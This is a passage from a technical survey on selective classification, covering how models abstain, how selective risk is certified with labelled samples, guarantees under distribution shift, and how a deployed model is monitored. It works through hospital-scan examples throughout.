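| Same for every input | 10.25% | 10.25% | 5.13% | 5.13% |
| Error estimates divided by four | 2.83% | 0.71% | 2.04% | 0.51% |
| Shuffled | 10.25% | 2.83% | 5.13% | 2.04% |

By this calculation, the shuffled scores look as good as the original ones, and the divided estimates look four times better. The evaluation was supposed to test whether the confidences are correct, but the calculation assumes that they are.

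### Selecting image captions

Some confidence scores are not meant to be probabilities. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) studied abstention by models that describe images in *Leveraging Data to Say No*. A caption can be any sentence, so there is no fixed list of labels to divide the probability among. One simple score is the similarity between the image and the caption, measured by a separate model that converts both into lists of numbers. But a similarity that indicates a good caption for one image may indicate a poor one for another, so a single threshold works badly.

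The method adds a memory of about 15 million captioned images. It finds the stored captions that best match the new image, averages their numerical representations, and measures how close the proposed caption is to that average. It then compares this closeness with that of altered captions in which some nouns have been replaced. A caption gets a high score only if it fits clearly better than the altered ones.

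On a standard set of photographs, the memory and the comparison lowered AURC from 13.6% to 10.9%. These percentages depend on the threshold for counting a caption as right, which Sarkar and colleagues set using a measure of similarity to captions written for the same image. The improvement is in how the scores rank captions, and turning those scores into an estimated error rate would require captions that someone has already judged.

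The method also works for classification, but a small memory from the wrong field gave worse results than no memory. For pictures of pets, AURC was 16.9% without a memory, 11.4% with the large general one and 22.8% with a memory of flower pictures. For chest X-rays in one collection, the general memory left AURC at about 27%, while memories of medical images lowered it to between 13% and 16%. Sarkar and colleagues expect that finding the best memory for a specialised field may take some trial and error, and each trial requires images with known captions.

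## Guarantees on the error among answered inputs

Kamath and colleagues could find the threshold that gave 80% accuracy only because they had labels for the test questions. A hospital that can label even a few hundred of its own scans can choose a threshold the same way and prove an upper limit on the selective risk. The proof holds for any model and any confidence scores, provided the labelled scans are a random sample of the scans the model will be used on. Without labels from the target population, any proof requires much stronger assumptions.

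### Certifying one threshold

Suppose the hospital fixes a threshold in advance and labels n randomly chosen scans that the model answers. It can skip the withheld scans, because the confidence score alone determines which ones they are. If the true selective risk is b, the chance that all n answers are right is (1 − b)ⁿ. For b = 5% and n = 59, this chance is just under 5%. If the hospital finds no errors in 59 answers, it can therefore certify a selective risk below 5% with 95% confidence, meaning that a threshold with a risk of 5% or more would pass the test less than 5% of the time. Certifying a risk below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 answers without an error.

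If the hospital finds k errors, the upper limit on the risk is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer, and δ is the accepted chance of a false certificate, here 0.05. The table gives the number of labelled answers needed.

| Errors found | To certify a risk below 5% | To certify a risk below 1% |
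|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These are minimum sample sizes, and with so few labels a threshold can easily fail the test even when its true risk is below the limit. In the example of 1,000 inputs, the selective risk at 80% coverage is 4.375%, so the chance that 59 labelled answers are all correct is only 7%. To have an 80% chance of certifying that this risk is below 5%, the hospital would need about 7,000 labelled answers. Even if the model answers only the most confident group, where the risk is 1%, the chance of passing with 59 answers is 55%.

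### Trying many thresholds

A user who tries several thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes is more likely to accept one that passed by luck. If 20 thresholds each had a risk of exactly 5%, and the user labelled 59 new answers for each, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 63%. Reusing the same labels for every threshold makes the results correlated, but the chance of wrongly certifying a threshold can still be well above 5%.

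*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a binary search to limit the number of thresholds tested. The method sorts the labelled inputs by confidence and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the upper limit on the risk is below the target, it moves to a looser threshold, and otherwise to a stricter one. With 5,000 labelled inputs, the search takes 13 steps, and the method allots a thirteenth of δ to each. This raises the minimum number of answers from 59 to 109. Splitting δ among all 5,000 possible thresholds would raise it to 225.

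The proof applies the binomial limit as if each threshold were fixed in advance, but the search chooses every threshold after the first based on labels it has already used. Some of the reported limits also look too low. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images to find a threshold that would keep the error rate among answered images below 1%, allowing a 0.1% chance of failure. The network answered 78.6% of the held-out images and was wrong on 0.92% of those, which is within the target. On the images used to choose the threshold, it made about 31 errors in 3,900 answers. For those counts, the binomial formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%.

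In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem with the search by listing the thresholds before looking at any labels. For each threshold, they calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the selective risk were exactly at the target. A small p-value is evidence that the risk is below the target. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, accepts a threshold if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of thresholds.

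A more efficient rule, fixed sequence testing, tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure. It needs no correction for the number of thresholds, because it can certify a threshold whose risk is above the target only if the first such threshold passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested selective classification on ImageNet photographs with a target risk of 15% and δ = 0.1. They used 5,000 labelled images to choose among 1,001 thresholds and checked the results on another 45,000. If the network answers 4,000 of the 5,000 images at a given threshold, that threshold passes under fixed sequence testing when the observed error rate on those 4,000 is at most about 14.3%. The Bonferroni correction lowers this limit to about 12.9%, so the network would have to abstain more often.

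They also left out thresholds at which the network answered fewer than 25 images. With a target of 15%, a threshold with only 14 answers can't pass even if all of them are correct, so a sequence that began with such strict thresholds would stop immediately.

None of these certificates limits the pointwise error. If one in ten answers is for a patient with a rare condition, and the model is wrong on 41% of those answers and 1% of the rest, the selective risk is 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all the errors may fall in one group, and recommend checking error rates separately for the groups that matter.

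### Conformal labelling

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where someone has a large batch of unlabelled inputs and wants to accept as many of a model's answers as possible. People label a random sample of the batch, which ensures that the sample and the rest come from the same population. The method, called conformal labelling, then compares the model's confidence in each remaining answer with its confidence in the mistakes it made on the sample. An answer's p-value is roughly the share of those mistakes that had higher confidence, so a small p-value means that the model was more confident in that answer than in nearly all of those mistakes.

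For example, if the model is wrong on 20% of the sample and 1,000 inputs remain, about 200 of the remaining answers should be wrong. If 20% of the known mistakes are confident enough to pass some cutoff, then about 40 of the 200 should pass it too. If 800 answers pass in total, the estimated error rate among them is 5%. The method chooses the loosest cutoff at which this estimate does not exceed the target.

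With 1,000 labelled ImageNet photographs and a target error rate of 10%, conformal labelling accepted 64.6% of one network's answers, with an average error rate of 9.82%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accepted 58.0%, with an error rate of 7.45%. Part of the difference arises because Geifman and El-Yaniv's method aims to keep the error rate below the target with a chosen probability, 80% in this comparison, while conformal labelling keeps only the average over many repetitions below it.

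A single run can therefore miss the target. Huang and colleagues repeated a test with a language model on multiple-choice questions 1,000 times, and the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 48% of the runs. With 1,000 labelled questions, the excess was usually small, and nine runs in ten stayed below about 11.4%. With 10 labelled questions, nine runs in ten stayed below 21.4%.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee for an even simpler rule, which picks the loosest threshold that meets the target on the labelled data. Selective risk is hard to analyse because raising the threshold can increase it if the newly withheld answers are correct. The proof relies on the rule being stable, meaning that a small change in the labelled data has little effect on the result.

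All of these guarantees hold even with a poor confidence score, but the model abstains more. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary confidence with a score called energy. The average error rate stayed just below 10% with both, but conformal labelling accepted 80% of the network's right answers with ordinary confidence and 51% with energy.

### Certificates after a distribution shift

These certificates apply only to the population that supplied the labels. In the earlier two-hospital example, labels from the first hospital could certify a risk below 11% for a model that answers every scan, but the model's error rate at the second hospital is 20%. Importance weighting corrects for the difference between populations only under covariate shift.

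Huang and colleagues tested conformal labelling on shifted inputs. They took the labelled sample from ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied the resulting cutoff to brightened ones. The table shows the results for a target of 10%.

| Brightness change | Network's overall error rate | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 9.85% |
| Mildest | 31.0% | 11.74% |
| Strongest | 47.3% | 11.75% |

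They conclude that the method is robust to moderate shifts. At the strongest level, the error rate among accepted answers stayed below the 17% to 18% it would have reached if it had risen in proportion to the overall error rate. It would have risen in proportion if the mistakes on brightened photographs had been as confident as those on ordinary ones, so the mistakes must have become less confident as the images became harder. At the mildest level, the rise was about proportional. The test covered only brightness, and a shift that produced many confident mistakes would raise the error rate among accepted answers more.

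### The worst labels that fit an ensemble

When the target inputs have no labels, a guarantee must hold for every set of labels that the assumptions allow. Balsubramani (2016), in *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, treats this as a game. The user has several predictors, their answers to a set of unlabelled yes-or-no questions, and a lower limit on each predictor's accuracy on those questions. The user chooses when to answer, and an adversary then chooses the worst labels consistent with the accuracy limits.

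Suppose two predictors are each right on at least 90% of the questions and disagree on 16%. Their error rates add up to at most 20%. Exactly one of them is wrong on each disagreement, so disagreements account for 16 of those 20 percentage points. That leaves at most 4 points for shared mistakes, each of which counts twice, so both predictors are wrong on at most 2% of the questions. Answering only when the predictors agree therefore gives a coverage of 84% and a selective risk of at most 2/84, or about 2.4%.

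Unlike the estimates from agreement in an earlier section, this limit does not assume that the predictors make independent mistakes. Shared mistakes make the limit weaker, but it remains true. If the predictors share all their mistakes, they never disagree, and the limit is the 10% that the user already knew.

For larger ensembles, Balsubramani finds the best rule by giving each predictor a weight σᵢ that is never negative. The score m of a question is the weighted sum of the predictors' answers, counted as +1 or −1. The rule gives the answer indicated by the sign of m with probability min(1, |m|), and otherwise abstains. If an abstention costs c, where a wrong answer costs 1 and c is at most 0.5, the best weights minimise

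−Σᵢ bᵢσᵢ + average of Ψ(m),

where bᵢ is twice the minimum accuracy of predictor i, minus one. The function Ψ(m) is |m| + 2c(1 − |m|) when |m| is at most 1, and |m| when it is larger. Half the minimum is the lowest worst-case loss that any rule can guarantee. A computer can find the weights about as easily as it can train a linear classifier.

In the example, each predictor gets a weight of 0.5 if c is above about 0.024. The score is then ±1 when the predictors agree and 0 when they disagree, so the rule answers whenever they agree and abstains whenever they disagree. Its worst-case loss is 0.02 + 0.16c. If c is below about 0.024, abstaining on every input is better, because the answers on which the predictors agree could be wrong up to about 2.4% of the time. This is Chow's rule with a worst-case error rate in place of the true probability of error.

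Balsubramani also solves the problem for a limited abstention rate, so the user doesn't have to choose a penalty for abstaining. If abstention is limited to 8% of the questions, half the disagreements still need an answer. Answering those by coin toss adds errors on 4% of the questions, which raises the limit on errors to 6% of all questions.

The method's weak point is its accuracy limits, which Balsubramani estimates from labelled data with the same distribution as the unlabelled questions, so the method does not by itself handle a distribution shift. If both predictors were only 85% accurate on the target data, they could share mistakes on 7% of the questions, and the selective risk could reach 8.3% instead of 2.4%.

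### Arbitrary test sets

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow any test set, including one chosen by an adversary who has inspected the model. But they assume that the correct labels follow a fixed rule from a known class, and that the same rule applies to the training and test inputs. This assumption excludes the reversed labels in the yes-or-no example. The class must also have a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on nine measurements, d is 10.

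In the earlier example of a disease with an unknown blood-measurement cutoff, El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule abstains on every patient in the gap between 4.1 and 4.6. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first checks how many of the test patients are in that gap. If there are 5 in 1,000, the model can answer them all and make at most 5 errors. If there are 200, it should abstain on them.

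In general, Rejectron works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier h that makes no errors on the labelled inputs.
2. It looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the labelled inputs but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those it has not yet rejected.
3. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search. Otherwise it stops.

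Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h gives wrong answers on at most a share ε of the test inputs. If it gave more, the true rule would meet the search criteria and the algorithm would not have stopped. The model also rarely abstains on new inputs from the training population, because Rejectron never rejects a labelled input and the new inputs resemble the labelled ones.

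Suppose there are n labelled inputs and n ordinary test inputs, and an adversary replaces as many of the test inputs as they like. With probability at least 1 − δ, the wrong answers amount to at most a share

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

of the final test set, and the rule would reject at most the same share of the original test inputs. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 5.9%. With n = 10,000 it is about 17%.

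Because ε* is a share of all test inputs, including those on which the model abstains, this guarantee does not directly limit the selective risk. If the model answers only 20% of a very unfamiliar test set, a limit of 5.9% on the whole set allows an error rate of up to about 30% among the answers. No method can limit how often the model abstains on an arbitrary test set, since the set may contain nothing like the training data.

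Defending against an adversary requires using the test inputs. A spammer could find one image that the model misclassifies and send it thousands of times. A rule for abstaining fixed beforehand would answer every copy or none, but Rejectron can detect the cluster of copies. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a version of this attack on images of handwritten letters. They also trained a model on lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A simple variant of their algorithm achieved high accuracy on the letters it answered, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals or the adversary's copies.

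Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, the guarantee requires the number of labelled inputs and the number of test inputs to both grow like d/ε², whereas ordinary learning without a shift needs a number that grows like d/ε. Noise makes the guarantee much weaker. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both populations, no method can in general keep errors and unnecessary abstentions below a level proportional to √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

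### Accepting or refusing the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a method that accepts or refuses a whole set of target inputs, rather than abstaining on single ones. It receives labelled training inputs and unlabelled target inputs, and if it accepts, it supplies a classifier that labels every input. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must not accept when the classifier's error rate on the target population is above ε. It must also accept, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the target inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

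In the blood-measurement example, such a method could count the target patients in the gap between 4.1 and 4.6. It accepts if they make up at most a share ε of the target set and refuses otherwise. Klivans and colleagues use this idea for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. With many measurements and a boundary that can be anywhere, a practical number of labelled inputs may not be enough to shrink the gap.

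Their more general approach compares moments, which are averages of the measurements, their squares, their products and so on. If the moments of the target inputs differ noticeably from those of the training distribution, the method does not answer. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer.

Matching moments are useful because the average of any polynomial depends only on moments. For instance, the average of (x − 1)² is the average of x² minus twice the average of x, plus one. If the first two moments are the same in both populations, so is this average, even if the populations differ in other ways. Klivans and colleagues consider rules that fit tightly between two simple polynomials, one never above the rule and one never below it. The squared difference between these polynomials is also a polynomial, so if its average is small on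 the training data and the moments match, its average is small on the target data too, and the classifier's low training error carries over to the target data.

With noisy labels, the guaranteed error rate is ε plus a multiple of λ, where λ is the lowest sum of training and target error that any single rule in the class can achieve. Klivans and colleagues proved that some such term is unavoidable. The λ term grows in proportion to the noise, while Goldwasser and colleagues' limit grows with the square root of the noise. Because λ depends on the target labels, the user cannot calculate this term from the available data.

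### Comparing the two kinds of refusal

The table compares the promises when the labels contain no noise.

| | Abstaining on single inputs | Refusing the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Few test inputs get a wrong answer | If the method accepts, few target inputs get a wrong answer |
| Answering | The model rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, even if others are strange | The method accepts if the target distribution equals the training distribution |
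| 200 of 1,000 patients in the gap | The model withholds up to 200 answers | The method withholds all 1,000 |

Abstaining on single inputs is more useful when a few strange inputs arrive among many ordinary ones. A method that tests the whole set may refuse all of it because of those few, and its second condition also allows it to refuse after a harmless shift. But an accepted set has full coverage, so its certificate directly bounds the selective risk.

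Klivans and colleagues proved that a method for abstaining on single inputs can be turned into one that decides whether to refuse a whole set, so the second problem is never much harder than the first. Suppose the original method wrongly answers fewer than 1% of the target inputs and abstains on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. The new method runs it on the target inputs, refuses the whole set if it abstains on more than 2% of them, and otherwise answers every input. An accepted set then has an error rate of at most about 3%, and a set of ordinary inputs will normally be accepted.

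Abstaining on single inputs appears to be much harder computationally. Rejectron is fast only if one can quickly find the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on any given labelled data. According to Klivans and colleagues, Kalai and Kanade showed in 2021 that abstaining on single inputs is equivalent to reliable learning, which must almost entirely avoid one type of error. Researchers believe that reliable learning takes impractically long even for rules that require every symptom on a list to be present. A fast method for those rules would also learn rules that require every symptom on at least one of several lists, which is a long-standing open problem.

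For linear classifiers through the origin, Klivans and colleagues' method runs in time that grows only as a power of d/ε, where d here is the number of measurements. The comparison with Kalai and Kanade's result is not entirely fair, because that result covers every training distribution, while Klivans and colleagues assume that the training inputs follow a known type of distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. Testing the whole target set can also take much longer than ordinary learning. For rules under which raising a measurement can never change the answer from yes to no, the time grows roughly as 2^√d for learning and as 2^d for certifying a target set. With 100 measurements, ignoring constants, learning takes about a thousand steps and certifying takes about 10³⁰.

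*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) continues this work for rules that require several linear conditions to hold at once. It gives improved algorithms and proves limits on how fast a broad family of algorithms can be.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, return to abstaining on single inputs, which now arrive one at a time. Some come from an ordinary population and an adversary injects the rest. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, and is not penalized for abstaining on an injected input. Work from 2023 had solved this problem for learners that know the distribution of ordinary inputs in advance. Yu and Blanchard remove that requirement for every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes the injected inputs beforehand.

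Over T inputs, their algorithm can keep both the errors and the unnecessary abstentions to about T^(3/4), ignoring constants, logarithms and the VC dimension. For a million inputs, that is about 32,000 of each, or 3%. They also prove that for some classes, every algorithm must make on the order of T^α errors or T^(1−α) unnecessary abstentions, for any α between 0 and 1. At α = 1/2, this lower bound is about 1,000 for a million inputs, far below 32,000, so a better algorithm may be possible. If the adversary can react to the learner's answers, the guarantee holds for linear classifiers and some other structured classes, but it is not known whether it holds for every class with a finite VC dimension. This setting is easier than one with no target labels because the learner sees the labels afterwards, although a variant of the algorithm uses only the labels of the inputs it answers.

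### Restricted classes of models

These guarantees cover linear classifiers, small decision trees and similar rules, while most deployed models are large neural networks. With a million labelled inputs, ε* exceeds 100% once the VC dimension is above about 24,000, and networks with millions of weights generally have a much higher VC dimension. The guarantees also assume that the correct labels follow a rule in the class, which nobody can verify, least of all on target inputs without labels.

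A guarantee without target labels requires some restriction, because otherwise those labels could be reversed. Goldwasser and colleagues note that before their work no such guarantee existed, even for rules as simple as an interval on a line. Klivans and colleagues note that earlier limits on the error for shifted data depended on a distance between the training and target populations that nobody knows how to calculate efficiently, even for linear classifiers. Their method assumes nothing about the distribution of the target inputs.

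Another reply is that the algorithms may be useful beyond the cases the theorems cover. A variant of Rejectron decides what to reject without using the training labels, so a user can combine it with any separately trained classifier. The experiments with handwritten letters support this, but they were small and do not extend the guarantee to large networks.

One could also apply the theory to only the last layer of a network, which is usually a linear classifier on features computed by the earlier layers. With 512 features and a million labelled inputs, ε* for two classes is about 15%. But the theorem would then require the correct labels to follow a linear rule in those features on the target inputs too, and a shift may break that relation.

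A user who can obtain target labels does not need any of these restrictions. The 299 labelled answers that certify a selective risk below 1% are enough for a network of any size. Guarantees without target labels matter mainly where labelling is impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a messaging platform that trains a classifier on public messages and also uses it on private ones, which privacy rules may forbid anyone to read and label.

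## Monitoring a deployed model that abstains

For each scan, a hospital compares e(x) with the threshold and either uses the model's answer or sends the scan to a doctor. At the end of a day, or for each site, it averages e(x) over all the scans and separately over those the model answered, and uses these averages to decide whether to keep the threshold, move it or withdraw the model.

The table shows three possible days in the example of 1,000 inputs, with a threshold of 0.2 and calibrated scores.

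| Inputs at confidence 0.99, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55 | Estimated risk | Coverage | Estimated selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 300, 150, 50 | 10.25% | 80% | 4.4% |
| 400, 300, 225, 75 | 13.5% | 70% | 4.9% |
| 100, 200, 300, 400 | 29.1% | 30% | 7.0% |

On the second day the scans are harder, but the selective risk rises by only half a point, because the model abstains on most of the extra doubtful scans. The doctors get 100 more scans to read. If they have time for only 200, the hospital must loosen the threshold so that the model answers 100 of the scans at 0.70, which raises the selective risk to 8%. On the third day the model answers fewer than a third of the scans and makes more errors on those, so the hospital may be better off without it.

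### From confidence scores to a batch estimate

*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) describes confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which estimates a yes-or-no classifier's performance from its confidence scores. The scores must be calibrated, so the user usually has to correct the model's raw scores with labelled data first. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) describes a simple method in which the user sorts the scores into bins of equal width and records the share of right answers in each. Each new answer gets the share recorded for its bin, and the average over a batch estimates the batch's accuracy. In early trials this worked as well as more complex predictors.

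If the scores are calibrated on the target data, the average is right in expectation and approaches the true accuracy as the batch grows, as Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) proved in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*. A single day's accuracy still depends on luck. CBPE treats each answer as the toss of a coin with its own chance of being wrong, so the number of wrong answers follows what statisticians call a Poisson binomial distribution, with

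mean = Σ e(xᵢ) and variance = Σ e(xᵢ)(1 − e(xᵢ)).

For the 800 inputs the model answered on the first day, the expected number of errors is 35, with a standard deviation of 5.7. On about 95% of such days, the model would make between 24 and 46 errors, a selective risk between 3.0% and 5.8%. If the hospital later found 60 errors, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

This interval accounts for chance variation but not for inaccurate confidence scores. With 100,000 answers, it would shrink to about 0.1 percentage points either side of the estimate, even if every score were 10 points too high. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which would be false if a scanner fault spoiled a whole morning's scans.

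CBPE can estimate other measures in the same way. Suppose a model answers "ill" for 100 patients, whose average probability of illness is 90%, and "healthy" for 900 patients, whose average is 2%. We expect 90 of the first group and 18 of the second to be ill. The model's accuracy is then about 97%, but it finds only 90 of the 108 ill patients, a sensitivity of 83%. If it instead abstains on 60 of the patients it called healthy, whose average probability of illness is 15%, nine of the 18 missed patients go to a doctor, and sensitivity among the answered patients rises to 91%.

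Kivimäki and colleagues tested the 95% intervals on simulated scores, with batches of 100 to 1,000 cases. The intervals contained the true value slightly more than 95% of the time. The test checks the mathematics but not the assumption that the scores are calibrated, because the simulation drew each label with the probability given by its score.

Tests of CBPE on real data used batches of 500 cases from eight datasets in TableShift, a collection for studying distribution shift. On data like the training data, the estimated accuracy was off by at most 0.41 points on average. After a shift, the average error was below 4 points on six of the datasets and 6.2 points on one about hypertension. On the last, from an online tutoring system, it was 31.6 points. The model's true accuracy had fallen from 94.2% to 58.6%, but CBPE still estimated it at about 90%. On the same dataset, the estimate of sensitivity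 was off by only 0.14 points, because the model answered "yes" to most cases and so found nearly all the positive ones.

The paper calls these figures mean absolute errors, but some of the corresponding figures in its simulations are negative. The figures must be averages of signed errors, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, so the estimates for single batches were often further off.

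CBPE is part of an open-source library from NannyML, a monitoring company that employs some of the paper's authors. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) used CBPE to estimate the F1 score of a classifier for objects in the sky whose true classes are unknown.

### Adjusting for a change in the inputs

In the earlier example of sharp and blurred scans, a confidence of 0.9 was calibrated at the source, but only 85% of predictions with that confidence were correct on a target where every scan was blurred. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) extends CBPE to such cases. Its method, PAPE, adapts the calibration to the new inputs. In this example, giving the blurred source scans more weight when fitting the calibration would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.85.

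Adjusting the score corrects both the error estimate for the site and the decision whether to abstain on each scan. With a threshold of 10%, the model would have answered a blurred scan when its estimated error was 10%, but now that the estimate is 15%, it sends the scan to a doctor.

In tests on more than 900 dataset-model combinations using US census data, PAPE estimated performance more accurately than the methods it was compared with. It needs only the original model's predictions and probabilities, so it can monitor a black-box model. But it was tested only on census tables, and it assumes covariate shift. If the relation between inputs and labels changes, adapting the calibration to the new inputs will not help.

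Some new inputs may be so unusual that the source data provide almost no information about them. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) describes a method that rejects inputs far from the training data in the network's internal representation. The method estimates accuracy from confidence on the remaining inputs and counts every rejected input as an error. If it rejects 5% of the images and estimates 92% accuracy on the others, its estimate for the whole batch is 87.4%. This is too low if the model gets some of the rejected images right. But if the deployed model abstains on exactly those images, its estimated accuracy on the images it does classify is 92%, which doesn't depend on any assumption about the rejected ones.

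### Testing for a fall in accuracy

A hospital with an estimate for each site still has to decide how large a fall in accuracy should count as a failure. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns this decision into a statistical test. It uses suitability signals, which are features of the model's output that are sensitive to covariate shift and indicate likely errors. The test compares accuracy on unlabelled user data with accuracy on a labelled test set, and is meant to ensure that any fall stays within a margin.

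A test can give such an assurance only if its null hypothesis is that the fall is too large. The null hypothesis of an ordinary test for a difference is that nothing has changed, so a site with very few inputs would nearly always pass.

For example, suppose the margin is 3 points and the average estimated chance of being right falls 2.2 points, from 89.75% on the test set to 87.55% at a new site. If each average comes from 1,000 inputs, and the chances vary as much as in the example of 1,000 inputs, the upper 95% limit on the fall is about 3.1 points. The site fails because this limit exceeds the margin, even though the estimated fall does not. With 4,000 inputs for each average, the limit is about 2.7 points and the site passes.

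Pouget and colleagues report that the filter reliably detected changes in accuracy caused by covariate shift in several classification tasks. It can do this only if the signals relate to errors at the new site in the same way as they did on the labelled data. If the estimated chances in the example were 5 points too high at the new site, the true fall would be 7.2 points, and collecting more inputs would only make the site more likely to pass.

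For a model that abstains, the margin should apply to accuracy on the inputs it answers. In the opening table, overall accuracy is 3.3 points lower on the second day than on the first, which is outside a 3-point margin. But the accuracy of the answers the hospital uses is only half a point lower.

A test for a change in the inputs cannot replace a test of accuracy. Dolin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose treating the two as separate statistical problems. Like Fukunaga and Kessell's test, a test for changed inputs would raise an alarm on the second day, when the answers are almost as reliable as before. It would not raise one after the earlier change to a broader definition of the disease, which increased the selective risk from 4.375% to 13.75%. CBPE, PAPE and a test based on the model's outputs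 would also miss that increase, so the hospital needs labels to detect it.

### Labels from the withheld cases

A hospital that sends doubtful scans to doctors gets labels for those scans as part of its normal work. In the example of 1,000 inputs, the doctors label the 200 withheld scans and find that the model would have been wrong on 33.75% of them. This figure greatly overstates the model's overall error rate. Nobody checks the 800 answers that patients receive, which have an error rate of 4.375%.

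The error rate in these labels also changes when the hospital moves the threshold, even though the model stays the same.

| Threshold | Scans withheld and labelled | Error rate in the labels | Error rate among the answered scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50 | 45% | 8.4% |
| 0.20 | 200 | 33.75% | 4.4% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 19.5% | 1% |

Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest more than halves the error rate measured on the labeled cases. A manager who saw only those cases might think the model had improved.

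The labels from withheld scans are still useful for checking calibration. After the definition of the disease was broadened, the doctors would find errors on 42.5% of the withheld scans instead of the expected 33.75%. The standard error is about 3.3 points in a sample of 200, so the difference would be a reason to investigate. But a new fault that made the model overlook a disease with 99% confidence would affect only answered scans, so it would not show up in the doctors' labels.

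Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also occurs when a lender learns only whether approved borrowers repay. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study it together with covariate shift. Their motivating example is a diagnostic or triage tool that one hospital developed and another wants to use. The two hospitals have different patients, and the first knows the outcome only for patients its doctors chose to test.

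Let D be 1 if a source case has a label and 0 otherwise, let π(x) be the chance that a source case with input x gets one, and let L be the model's loss. Ulichney and Coston show that the target risk is

R_target = E_source[ (p_target(X) / p_source(X)) · (D / π(X)) · L ].

The first ratio is the importance weight for covariate shift. The second corrects for selective labelling by, for example, counting a labelled case ten times if it had a one-in-ten chance of being labelled.

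In the earlier example of two hospitals, the model is wrong on 5% of easy scans and 30% of hard ones. Of 1,000 scans at the first hospital, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. Doctors label a tenth of the easy scans and half of the hard ones, and find 4 errors among the 80 easy scans and 30 among the 100 hard ones. At the second hospital, 40% of scans are easy. The table gives the estimated error rate for the second hospital, which is the weighted number of errors divided by the total weight of the 180 labelled scans.

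| Correction | Weight of an easy scan | Weight of a hard scan | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 18.9% |
| Selective labels only | 10 | 2 | 10.0% |
| Covariate shift only | 0.5 | 3 | 27.1% |
| Both | 5 | 6 | 20.0% |

The true error rate is 20%. The uncorrected estimate happens to be close because the scans the doctors labelled and the scans at the second hospital are both mostly hard. Correcting for only one of the two problems makes the estimate worse.

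Another way to estimate the same risk is to use the labelled cases to predict the model's expected loss for each kind of input, then average the predictions over the target inputs. Here that gives 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30%, again 20%. Ulichney and Coston's estimator combines the predictions with a weighted correction based on the observed losses. Estimators of this kind can remain correct if either the predictions or the weights are wrong, but not if both are. On eICU, a database of electronic health records, their estimator tracked the true target risk more closely than methods that correct for only one of the problems or combine the two corrections more simply.

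The formula needs four assumptions:

1. Among source cases with the same input, whether a case gets a label does not depend on what the label is.
2. The probability of each label given the input is the same in the source and the target.
3. Every kind of source case has at least some minimum chance of getting a label.
4. No kind of input is more than a fixed number of times as common in the target as in the source.

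An abstaining model satisfies the first assumption if the confidence score alone decides which scans the doctors see, because the choice then depends only on the input. But the third assumption fails, because a scan the model answers has no chance of getting a label, and no weighting can correct for that.

If the hospital instead learns about answered scans when patients return with symptoms, the first assumption fails. Suppose 60% of the 35 patients with wrong answers return, along with 5% of the 765 with right answers. About 59 scans then get a label, and 35% of those had a wrong answer. Weighting by the contents of the scan would not correct this, because whether patients with similar scans return depends on whether they are ill. Ulichney and Coston note that neither of the first two assumptions can be tested directly with the available data.

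### Auditing the answered cases

The hospital can make up for the missing labels by having doctors check a random sample of the answered scans. If they check 100 of the 800, they will find about 4.4 errors on average. Multiplying by eight gives an estimate of about 35 errors among all the answered scans, and adding the 67.5 errors among the withheld scans gives the correct total of 102.5.

With so few audited scans, the estimate varies a lot from one sample to the next. For n audited answers with a true error rate b, the 95% margin of error is about

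1.96 × √(b(1 − b)/n).

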